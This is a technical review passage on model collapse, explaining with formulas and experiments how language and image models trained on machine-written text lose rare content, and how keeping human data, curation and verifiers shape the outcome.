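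In another version, the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original articles into every generation's training data. Perplexity then rose only slightly, but this version also used ten training passes instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the human text. Le changed only the share of human text in a similar experiment with the same model. After ten generations, perplexity reached 102 without human text and levelled off at 68 with a tenth human text.

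The best-known result of the *Nature* experiment is a series of continuations of one passage about medieval masons and church towers. The model trained on real articles continues with Revival architecture. The next generation moves on to St Peter's Basilica, which it places in Rome and then in Buenos Aires. By the fifth generation the output is a long list of languages. The ninth begins with architecture and turns into a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The series shows a model losing its subject, but it is less useful as evidence about facts, because OPT-125m was unreliable before it was trained on machine-written text. The first continuation already contradicts itself by dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century.

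Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the later models' output. Over the generations, the first model assigned high probability to more of the output, but a growing minority was text it would almost never have produced. The later models were therefore introducing rare errors as well as losing rare human content. To check whether repetition was the cause, the researchers penalised repeated phrases during generation. The models then avoided repetition by choosing worse continuations, which doubled perplexity compared with the original.

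The drift mathematics assumes fair random draws, but the models in the *Nature* paper wrote their text by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step (five in this case) and outputs the best. This systematically favours common text. Such a preference can remove many more rare words than chance alone. When Le had OPT-125m sample at random and kept the half of the samples that the model rated most probable, 5 per cent of the rare words survived ten generations, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. Beam search differs from this filter but also favours probable text, so the *Nature* result probably reflects both chance loss and a bias towards the typical.

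The other complication is that every generation wrote its continuations from blocks of real Wikipedia text. This made the loop milder, because human writing still influenced the output even when none of it went into the training data. In Le's version, which removed these prompts, perplexity rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations. Le's starting perplexity differs from the original 34 because the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

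### How fast the loss is

Collapse "with probability 1" says nothing about how long it takes. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the speed for simple distributions. They found that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original corpus. Their formula gives these approximate chances of survival when each generation's batch is as large as the original corpus:

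| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

For the bell curve, the number of generations before the variance nears zero is proportional to the sample size. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time when samples are large and the fitting is close to optimal. They tested the word formula by simulating n-gram models that produced a million tokens of Wikipedia-style text per generation. The formula held well even for models that use context, although the theory does not cover such models.

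This is reassuring only for common content. A corpus of trillions of words contains "Canberra" so often that drift could not remove it in any realistic number of generations. But the risk depends on the number of occurrences, so a flood in a small village that two web pages describe is just as exposed in a huge corpus as in a small one. Seddik and colleagues raise a related problem. There are so many possible contexts that even a large corpus contains few examples of what follows any particular one, so the range of continuations after each one could narrow quickly. However, their proof treats each context as unrelated to all others, while real language models learn from similar contexts together. The proof cannot show how much this slows the loss.

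### Restarting or carrying on

Experiments with neural networks give a wider range of speeds, partly because researchers run the loop in two ways. Some start every generation from the same pretrained model, so only text passes from one generation to the next. Others continue training the previous generation's model, so its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) are also passed on.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, compared restarting from the base model each generation with carrying the weights forward, using OPT-125m and 1,000 short extracts from software documentation. As in the *Nature* experiment, the extracts served as prompts, and the models trained only on the continuations. After each of 50 generations, the researchers asked the model a fixed set of questions and converted each answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They then measured, on a logarithmic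 scale, how much space the answers filled. The measure fell by about 151 when they restarted from the base model and by about 1,537 when they carried the weights forward. This means that the typical variance along each of the 384 dimensions fell to about two-thirds of its original value in the first case and to about 2 per cent in the second. The size of the effect depends on the measure, however, because a second, deliberately cautious one hardly changed when the weights carried over. Gu and colleagues interpret that result as a sign of early collapse.

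Restarting each generation from the pretrained model helps because that model can still produce many words the loop has dropped, so the rule that lost words never return no longer holds. In Le's version of the *Nature* experiment, which restarted every time, 59 per cent of the rare words survived ten generations, while the drift calculation predicted 33 per cent. To test this explanation, Le used abstracts of language-research papers written after OPT's pretraining, with 30 per cent fresh human text in each generation. Compared with a model trained only on fresh text, the average penalty on rare words was 0.48 higher with restarts. It was 0.83 higher when the weights carried over, and that gap was still growing.

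Experiments that restart from a model trained on human text indirectly give the new model human data. A company that pretrained a model from scratch on a largely machine-written corpus would not have this extra data, so these experiments may understate how much rare content its model would lose.

Not every model shows the difference. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) carried weights forward in StableLM-2-1.6B and found that its variety and perplexity matched those of the version with restarts. But they followed it for only five generations, and in Gu and colleagues' experiment the decline became much steeper around the twentieth.

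### Rapid collapse from a software setting

Liu and Han also found that some rapid collapses come from how the software draws random numbers. A program that generates text picks each token partly at random, and a starting number called a seed determines the sequence of random draws. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, setting one seed for a batch gives every request in it the same draws. A phrase that these draws tend to select appears in many texts at once, and training on those texts makes it more probable. If the researcher reuses the seed in the next generation, the same draws tend to select the phrase again.

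Liu and Han ran the loop on eight models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, restarting from the base model each time. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that are unique. With a repeated seed, this share fell from 98 to 15 per cent in three generations in StableLM-2-1.6B, and it fell similarly in six other models. With a separate seed for every request, it stayed above 98 per cent in all seven. Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the released data of one peer-reviewed study of model collapse, but did not check how many other published results it affects. This fault is unlikely to explain the *Nature* result, because beam search normally makes no random draws.

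The text still degraded when the seeds were fixed. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and the perplexity of their text, measured with an older model, rose to between 1.3 and about 2 times its starting value. The other three became incoherent within three generations. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up writing strings of brackets and punctuation. Nearly all its four-word sequences were still unique, so a measure of variety can stay high even when the text has become meaningless.

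Most of these experiments have a model imitate its own output, whereas text on the web comes from many models. Liu and Han also had three models write into a shared pool and train on it. In a short run with separate seeds, none of the three lost its variety, but this does not show what would happen with a larger mixture over many generations.

None of these researchers pretrained a large model from scratch on its predecessors' output. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily show collapse in larger models without fine-tuning, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. These from-scratch experiments use n-gram models and very small networks, and the rest fine-tune models with at most 4 billion parameters on a few thousand short texts. There is strong evidence that imitation loses rare content when nothing replaces it, since the mathematics and the experiments agree. It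 is much less certain how fast a leading model would lose that content, because the speed depends on how often each piece occurs, how faithfully the model copies it and how much human text is added in each round of training.

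## Whether keeping human text in the training data prevents the loss

The main objection to the replacement experiments is that developers can still train on older human text, such as books, newspaper archives and web pages from before 2022. Researchers have proved that keeping this text and adding machine-written text to it limits the damage, but the proofs depend on what kind of errors the machine-written text contains.

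### Why accumulation limits the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement and accumulation in linear regression, which predicts a number, such as the price of a house, from a weighted sum of inputs, such as its size and age. Suppose there are d true weights, and the first model estimates them from T real sales whose prices contain random noise of variance σ². That model then prices the same houses, with fresh noise added, and the next model learns from those prices. The error is the average squared gap between a model's predictions and the true rule. Under replacement, as earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and others had shown, the error of the nth model is:

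σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Under accumulation, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² takes the place of n. That sum is always below π²/6, or about 1.64. The tenth model's error is ten times the first model's under replacement, but 1.55 times under accumulation. For the hundredth model, the multiples are 100 and 1.63.

The squares arise because each new batch is mixed with the earlier data. When the tenth model trains, the newest batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the fitted weights only a tenth as far as it would alone. The error depends on the square of that shift, so the batch adds a hundredth as much error as it would alone.

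Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third loop, which discards the old data but has the latest model generate a batch as large as the accumulated pool each time. The multiplier is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which reaches only 2.9 for the tenth model but has no upper limit. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the volume of data, and the rest comes from keeping the old data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows, for several simple distributions, that even purely synthetic training can stay stable if the batches grow faster still.

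A similar result holds for the bell curve from the previous section, which eventually loses all its variance under replacement. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Collapse or Thrive?* that under accumulation its expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of the original. Their formula gives 98 per cent for batches of 100 and 84 per cent for batches of ten.

### Tests on generative models

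Gerstgrasser and colleagues then pretrained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. In each generation they trained a new model from scratch and had it write as many stories as the original collection contained. When these stories replaced the earlier ones, the average penalty on the original kind of text rose with every generation. By the eighth, one model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the penalty stayed level or fell. When larger batches of new stories replaced the old ones, the models still got worse, but more slowly, as the regression result predicts.

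GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was machine-written. The experiment shows that accumulation preserves whatever the first corpus contained, whether or not people wrote it.

Kazdan and colleagues ran a similar test on Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning them on about 12,500 examples of instructions and replies. Replacement made the models steadily worse over ten rounds, but accumulation did not.

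Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models called variational autoencoders on photographs of faces. These models were a partial exception because their error still rose slowly under accumulation. Later models continued to produce men and women but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses and accessories. The average error can therefore stay nearly steady while uncommon features disappear.

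### The dispute over what "collapse" means

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three concern the average error on real data and require any increase, a catastrophic increase or an increase without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution, which may lose its variance, its tails or one of its peaks, or gain content that never occurred in the original. The last concerns how much a model improves with more data.

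The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators on a fixed set of real photographs plus the output of earlier generations. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the images got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the distance stopped growing.

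Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers discard all earlier data after each generation. They say that developers in practice use more computing power each time, improve the quality of their data and add to their stock of both real and synthetic text. They consider the worst outcomes readily avoidable under those conditions. But they see the loss of rare kinds of text, the tails of the distribution, as a real threat that has had too little attention.

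The argument that full replacement is unrealistic is convincing. The judgement about which other conditions are realistic is harder to check, because leading developers publish so little about their data. Schaeffer and Kazdan also helped write the accumulation studies that this judgement favours. Even a model that never fails catastrophically could lose obscure facts and minority views.

### When more data stops helping

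In Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, the result is much less favourable to mixing. They too study linear regression, but a fixed share p of the training data follows a slightly wrong rule. If N is the number of training examples and c² measures how wrong that rule is, then for large N the error is roughly:

σ²d/N + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If σ² = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 and a tenth of the data is synthetic, each term is 0.01 at 10,000 examples. At a million examples, the first term is 0.0001 but the second is still 0.01, so the error is about a hundred times what it would be with real data alone. If only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, which hardly matters until there are about a million examples. When Dohmatob and colleagues say that 1 per cent can cause collapse, they mean that the error stops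 falling as data is added, not that the model breaks down.

Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor but does not remove it. As the data grows, the best weight for them approaches zero. Larger models don't necessarily help either. Dohmatob and colleagues analyse simplified neural networks and find that poor synthetic data usually harms larger ones more, although this trend can reverse beyond a certain size.

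Their evidence from language models is weaker than their theory. They trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with stories written by another GPT-2 model, and even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement that came with more training data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but these runs did not reach that point. The improvement did stop in their experiments with a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

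The two regression results are compatible because they assume different errors. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' loop, each model's mistakes come from random noise, which partly averages out. In Dohmatob and colleagues' model, all the synthetic data is wrong in the same way, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. Real machine-written text surely contains both kinds of error. A chatbot may guess a person's birthday differently each time, but it will also repeat the same phrases across millions of documents.

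The result may also be too pessimistic in practice because the regression assumes that real and synthetic inputs look exactly alike, so the model must fit a single rule to both. A language model can use context, and might learn that one kind of page tends to be reliable about birthdays and another does not. But it can do this only where it can recognise machine-written text, and it is less likely to recognise a factual error in an otherwise ordinary page than a chatbot's style.

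Missing rare content is a consistent error of this sort. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) considers synthetic data that lacks the tails of the original data, where the rare content lies, and describes collapse as a change in how fast models improve with more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no amount of such synthetic data restores the rate of improvement that real data gives, but enough real data does.

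### Fixed archives, fresh text and limited budgets

Alemohammad and colleagues compared keeping a fixed set of real data with adding fresh real data in every generation. In their image experiments, the fixed set only slowed the decline. With enough fresh data, quality and diversity held up, and the eventual result no longer depended on how good the first model was.

Another reason to want new material for text is that facts about the world change. In these experiments the truth stays fixed, so an old sample still represents it. An archive that ends in 2022 can preserve what people had observed by then, but it can't record that a town closed its bridge in 2025. If most later accounts of the bridge are machine-written, the model's answer depends on whether those accounts are based on somebody's observation.

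Accumulation also requires developers to train on the entire pool, which takes more compute with each generation. Kazdan and colleagues therefore let the pool grow but drew a training set of constant size from it. If every generation adds as much text as there was originally, the original text makes up about a tenth of the training set by the tenth generation. They tested this in five settings, including small language models pretrained on TinyStories. The error grew faster than with full accumulation and more slowly than with replacement. It usually levelled off, but at a higher level than with full accumulation.

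A page about a flood in a small village may well be missing from such a training set. But the page is still in the pool, as it would not be if machine-written text had replaced the human text, so a later draw can include it.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that adding a little synthetic data reduced the error when real data was scarce, because it filled gaps between the real examples. When real data was plentiful, any synthetic data increased the error.

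| Study | Real data in each generation | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replacement | None after the first | Grows without limit |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation | All the original data, a shrinking share | At most 1.64 times the first model's |
| Kazdan and colleagues, fixed budget | A shrinking sample of the original data | Usually levels off, but higher |
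| Alemohammad and colleagues, fixed set | The same images each time | Worse than the first model's |
| Alemohammad and colleagues, fresh data | Enough new images each time | No progressive decline |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A constant share | A floor that more data cannot lower |

### The single data point

In 2026, news reports described a proof that one piece of real data is enough to prevent collapse. The proof is in *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a preprint later published in *Physical Review Letters*. The paper studies exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin toss, each described by a fixed set of parameters. In every round, a model generates M observations, the researchers add some from outside, and the next model learns from all of them. With maximum-likelihood fitting and no outside data, the model always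 collapses. For several of these distributions, a single outside observation per round prevents collapse, even if M is enormous.

One outside observation among a million generated ones matters here, although ordinary statistics would suggest that it makes no difference. The generated observations move the model at random, and on average they leave it where it was rather than bringing it closer to the truth. The outside observation moves it slightly towards the truth in every round, and these small movements add up over many rounds.

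Adding real data can prevent a model from collapsing and still leave it inaccurate. Suppose a real coin is fair, and the model is a single number, its estimate of the chance of heads. In each round, the model generates 1,000 flips, the experimenter adds one flip of the real coin, and the model makes a new estimate from all 1,001 flips. Without the real flip, the estimate would eventually get stuck at 0 or 1. The real flip prevents this, but Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that, in the long run, the estimate is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With m real flips per round, it is about as accurate as an estimate from 2m + 1 real flips alone. To get reliably close to a half, the experimenter needs to add hundreds of real flips each round.

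The result also depends on the model having few parameters. Every flip helps estimate the one number that describes the coin. In a language model, a document about a bakery gives almost no information about the flood in the village. Even in a simple model with a separate probability for each word, if one human-written word were added per round, a lost word that makes up one in a million words of human text would return only about once in a million rounds.

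Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and operate under very different conditions. Infobae's *Investigadores trabajan para evitar el acúmulo de alucinaciones de la IA* (2026) reports that the team found a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of network, and hopes to test larger models next.

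Another remedy in the paper is to build a prior expectation into the fitting, for example by penalising extreme parameter values. This also prevents collapse in some of the models, but the final model then reflects the algorithm's assumptions instead of amplifying chance patterns in the data.

### How much human text is enough

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, calculated how much weight to give human data. They assume that developers receive n new human observations in each round, combine them with m from the previous model, and cannot keep the older human data, perhaps because of privacy law. If k is the ratio n/m, the best constant weight for the human data is:

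w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, w, the best weight for the human data, is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With ten times as much synthetic data as human data, w is 0.27, whereas pooling the data would give the human part a weight of 0.09. In this second case, by He and colleagues' formula, the long-run error in estimating an average is 27 per cent of the error from using the new human data alone if developers use the best weight, and 52 per cent if they pool everything.

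Synthetic data helps in both cases because it carries information from earlier human data that developers no longer have. This assumes that each model's errors are due to chance. If the errors are instead consistent, as Dohmatob and colleagues assume, the best weight for synthetic data approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

The human data needs much less weight to keep the error finite than to give the best estimate. For the variance of a bell curve, with 100 synthetic observations per round, a weight of about 1 per cent is enough to keep the error finite. The weight that gives the best estimate can be twenty or more times this minimum.

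To apply such weights, developers must know which text is human. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a method that does not require this knowledge. It changes the training penalty so that words the model already predicts with high confidence count for less and less predictable text counts for relatively more. The method delays collapse but does not rule it out. The researchers who developed it found that models could tolerate a share of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high before they showed signs of collapse.

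A percentage may also be the wrong way to measure how much human text is enough. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models fitted by maximum likelihood can stay accurate even as the human share approaches zero, provided that new machine-written data is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. The proof relies on standard statistical assumptions, and the sample size needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations. When those assumptions don't hold, collapse can come arbitrarily quickly, as the paper shows with artificial examples.

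*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models that learn from one another as a network and finds that a model collapses if its data traces back to an unstable source. A model trained only on machine-written data can remain stable if the model that generated the data is stable.

Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) ask in *Language Generation with Replay* whether a learner can succeed at all when its own output is fed back to it. They set up a game in which an adversary secretly chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of valid sentences, from a known collection. In each round the adversary shows the learner one sentence, which is either valid or something the learner produced earlier, even if it was a mistake. The learner wins if, from some point on, it produces only valid sentences that it has not seen.

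Whether replay does harm depends on which guarantee the learner must meet. If it must succeed after a fixed number of different examples, the same for every possible language, it needs no more examples with replay than without. If the number may depend on the language, the learner can succeed on some collections of languages without replay but not with it. A third guarantee allows the learner as long as it needs, provided that the adversary eventually shows every valid sentence. This guarantee still holds with replay whenever the possible languages can be listed one by one, but not always for larger collections.

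A learner could defend itself by ignoring any sentence that matches its own past output. Racca and colleagues compare defences of this kind to data cleaning and watermarking. Such defences can fail because the adversary may show a valid sentence only after the learner has produced it, and the learner then can't tell whether the sentence confirms its output or only repeats it.

These results concern what is possible in the worst case, so they don't give a minimum share of human text. They also don't address variety. A learner that produces only weather reports wins the game as long as the reports are valid and new, even if the language also contains poems.

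### Evidence from larger training runs

One large-scale example is Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers deliberately used synthetic or model-rewritten text for more than half of its pretraining mix. The model still performed well for its size, so a large share of synthetic text does not necessarily ruin a single generation of models when developers choose the material carefully.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes evidence that certain mixtures of real and synthetic data can make training more efficient, citing Kang and colleagues. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures. The synthetic data included web text that a model had rephrased and textbook-style text that a model had composed. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds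 ordinary web text reached a given level of prediction error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Textbook-style text alone gave notably worse results in many subject areas, and mixtures that contained it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

The difference makes sense, because a rephrased page still depends on the original page and on whatever its author observed, while a textbook passage written from a model's memory depends only on what that model retained. But Kang and colleagues studied a single round of training, and the advantage of rephrasing might not last if later models rephrased text that earlier models had already rephrased.

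There is less evidence about machine-written text that crawlers collect by accident. In 2024, the Hugging Face team that built FineWeb, a public corpus drawn from Common Crawl, trained small models on individual snapshots of the web. Phrases typical of chatbots had become much more common since ChatGPT's release, but models trained on the newer snapshots did no worse on standard tests. This is reassuring about the short term, but machine-written pages were much rarer then than in 2026, and standard tests contain few of the obscure facts that a model would lose first.

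Fine-tuning experiments show the value of new human material more directly. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares three ways to fill a training set of fixed size in physics and mathematics: new real questions, more generated answers to existing questions, and questions that a model derives from existing ones. New real questions generally worked best. Extra answers to the original questions worked better than derived questions when the total number of examples was equal. Derived questions had looked useful at first only because they increased that total.

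### Why a stable model can still be biased

In most of these studies, success means that the error stops growing. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), which concerns image generators, states that when real data stays in the training data, later generations stop getting worse but remain further from the real distribution than the first generation was. The gap is modest in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, where the error is at most 64 per cent above the first model's, but this limit applies only to errors without a consistent direction.

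In their formula for accumulation, the error that enters with the ith batch has 1/i of its full effect on the fitted weights. If each model instead adds the same small slant b to what it writes, the slants don't cancel, and their total is b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). The total is 1.9b by the tenth generation, 4.2b by the hundredth and 6.5b by the thousandth. It grows more and more slowly but without limit, even though all the original human text is still in the pool.

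Keeping a constant share of unslanted human text in the training data limits how large the slant can grow. Suppose that a share h of every training corpus is human, that the rest comes from the previous model, and that each model adds the slant b when it writes. The slant a model learns settles at b(1 − h)/h, which is b if half the corpus is human and 4b if a fifth is. Once the slant has settled, a researcher who checked only whether successive models were getting worse would find nothing wrong.

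## How selection and built-in biases decide where models end up

The last calculation assumed that every model's writing is slightly biased in the same direction. Models could share a bias because they learn some patterns more easily than others, or because the people and programs that choose which text to keep favour some patterns. Either can keep the models at one point for as long as the loop runs.

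Suppose researchers run the same training loop twice, starting from two corpora that record different facts. If both runs end with the same model, the learner or the selector has determined the endpoint, and the facts in the starting corpora no longer affect it. In this precise sense, the model is "anchored to artificial patterns". Its output may still be right about some things, but only by coincidence.

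### Iterated learning

Psychologists studied loops of this kind long before chatbots. In an iterated learning experiment, one person learns a rule from examples and then produces the examples for the next person. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Kalish and others in which people settled on a straight upward line within one to four generations, whatever relation the first learner had seen.

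Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a general version for Bayesian learners in the same year. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed examples under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. If all learners share a prior, and each picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and generates the next learner's examples from it, the probability of picking each hypothesis converges to its prior probability as the chain gets longer.

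Take the past tense of "wring". Under hypothesis R (regular), speakers say "wringed" nine times in ten and "wrung" once. Under hypothesis I (irregular), the proportions are reversed. Every learner gives R a prior of 0.8, because most verbs are regular, and hears a single example. After hearing "wrung", a learner gives R the posterior

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.308

and after hearing "wringed", 0.973. If the first speaker follows I, as English speakers in fact do, the first learner picks R with probability 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973, or about 0.37. For the second learner the figure is 0.57, for the third 0.68, and by the tenth it is 0.80. If the first speaker had followed R, the tenth learner's figure would also be 0.80.

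The chain drifts toward the prior even though none of these learners reasons badly, because the first speaker's evidence enters the chain only once, while the prior enters again with every learner. Giving each learner more examples slows the drift but doesn't change the endpoint. With ten examples each instead of one, the chain takes about 290 generations to get halfway to the prior.

The endpoint also depends on how learners choose. If they always adopted the more probable hypothesis instead of picking at random, this chain would end split evenly between R and I. With a prior of 0.95 on R, they would adopt R whatever they heard, and hypothesis I would disappear. Fresh evidence would also move the endpoint. If each learner were equally likely to hear the original speaker or the previous learner, the probability of R would settle at 0.51.

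### The same loop with language models

A language model has no explicit prior, but its design and training make some patterns easier to learn than others. Guo and colleagues treat these biases as serving the same role as a prior. They describe this as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence, because nobody has shown when ordinary training behaves like Bayesian sampling.

The researchers fine-tuned two openly available models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, over ten generations. In each generation, the latest model continued 50,000 short prompts, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the results. The share of regular forms in a fixed set of verbs rose steadily, from 62 to 87 per cent in English, from 48 to 70 per cent in German and from 71 to 91 per cent in Turkish. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly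 survived to the tenth. Drift alone would not explain this, because "wrung" is the usual form in human writing and chance would more often have eliminated "wringed".

Sentence types that depend on the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after an average of 4.2 generations, compared with 8.7 for plain grammatical patterns such as simple transitive sentences.

To see whether the starting point mattered, Guo and colleagues began some chains with ordinary human text and others with artificial text that had no irregular forms. They scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. In the chains that began with human text, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In those that began with artificial text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. If the chains were converging to a shared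 prior, we would expect similar final scores like these. But the results only suggest convergence, because the score was still falling when the human-text run ended, and two quite different bodies of text can have the same score.

In one version, the researchers had a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, rate each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements agreed with one another and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. Keeping the best 70 per cent gave a tenth-generation score of 0.48, compared with 0.33 for a random 70 per cent, which was about the same as with no filter.

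The "prior" in this experiment is partly human, because every generation restarted from a model that had learned from human text. A chain that reverts to that model's biases therefore reverts, in part, to what people wrote. Models pretrained from scratch would revert only to the biases of the architecture and the training procedure.

### Typical text and text that meets a standard

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a filter preserved structure that unfiltered copying lost. Riis has a theorem about when this happens in the n-gram models described earlier. The models in the theorem have a short memory but can look a few words ahead before they publish text. Riis calls a body of text shallow if a model with the same short memory but no ability to look ahead could reproduce even its longer patterns. A poem whose alternate lines rhyme is not shallow for a model that sees only the last two words.

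If writers publish whatever they generate, which Riis calls descriptive publication, the only corpora that stay the same from one generation to the next are shallow ones, where looking ahead brings no benefit because no deeper structure is left. Under normative publication, writers favour text that meets a standard. If the standard requires structure that no short-memory model can produce, the stable corpus keeps some of it. Riis measures how much as the gap, in bits, between the corpus and what a short-memory model trained on it would write. The gap stays above zero and can be at most L log₂ s, where L is the lookahead in words and s is the vocabulary size. With a five-word vocabulary and a lookahead of two words, the maximum is about 4.6 bits.

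The normative half of the theorem offers limited reassurance, because it assumes a standard that already demands deep structure. It does not show that publishers apply such standards, and text can have deep structure without being true. Riis notes that in open-ended prose, selection may only reinforce what editors and audiences already favour. In a demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, the filter removed continuations that would soon have led the model into word sequences absent from its training text. This let the model use its full context for longer, but its text became more repetitive.

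Selection by a good standard also has a drawback. If only finished proofs and working programs become public, later models can learn to imitate results, but they will have no failed attempts to learn from about how people search for them.

### What repeated curation does

Most selection on the web follows people's preferences rather than a formal standard. The image generator Midjourney has offered users four versions of each picture and let them enlarge one. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects the images they chose. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when each model trains on choices like these.

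In their set-up, the current model produces K candidates, and a curator picks one. The chance of picking x is proportional to exp(r(x)), where the reward r(x) is a number for how much the curator likes it. If pₜ(x) is the probability that the model of generation t produces x, the next model has

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x)

H(x) = average of K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + S)

where S is the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 candidates, and the average is over random draws of those candidates. An output that tends to beat its rivals has H above 1 and becomes more common.

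Suppose a town closed a bridge for several dull reasons, and a model gives the accurate account 90 per cent of the time and a neat but false story 10 per cent of the time. Readers choose between two answers at a time, and when they see one of each, they pick the neat story six times in ten. If the neat story has share p, that share is multiplied by H = 1 + 0.2(1 − p) each generation, so it rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent in the next generation. It reaches 43 per cent after ten generations and 85 per cent after twenty. If readers chose from a very large number of answers, the neat story's odds would grow by half each generation, and its share would reach about 86 per cent after ten. The real reasons for the closure affect the outcome only if they affect which answers readers choose.

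Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with no other data, all the probability ends up on the highest-rewarded outputs that the first model could produce. The first corpus determines only which outputs are available and the proportions among those that tie for first place. They also show that, with many candidates, t rounds of curation have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training that raises a model's expected reward while penalising departures from the original model. Each extra round of curation corresponds to a weaker penalty. People who repost the chatbot answers they like are therefore post-training models, slowly and without planning to.

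Mixing in human text reduces the shift but doesn't eliminate it. If human text contains the neat story 10 per cent of the time and makes up half of every training corpus, the model eventually produces that story about 12 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 25 per cent if a fifth of the corpus is human, and to 55 per cent if a tenth is. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the model can move, but only when the curated share is small enough. With four candidates, as in Midjourney, that share must be below a quarter.

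A reward can also distort properties it does not directly target. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten equal-sized classes, such as planes and cats. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those that an image classifier labelled with high confidence. They did not select for any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and over ten rounds the mix became increasingly uneven. When they added real images to every round, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

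These results assume that curators' tastes never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Without outside reference data, any single kind of output can then permanently dominate if the model and its users start close enough to it. The endpoint would depend more on where they happened to start than on any settled preference. With a large enough share of reference data in each round, the system reaches the same endpoint from any start, and the choice of reference data helps decide where that endpoint lies.

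### Verifiers that are partly wrong

A verifier differs from a curator in aim, since it is supposed to keep what is correct and not what people like. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how reliable it has to be. A model answers yes-or-no questions and gets a share p wrong. A verifier keeps each correct answer with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ, and the next model trains only on what it kept. With unlimited data, the next model is right every time if p is below

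p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

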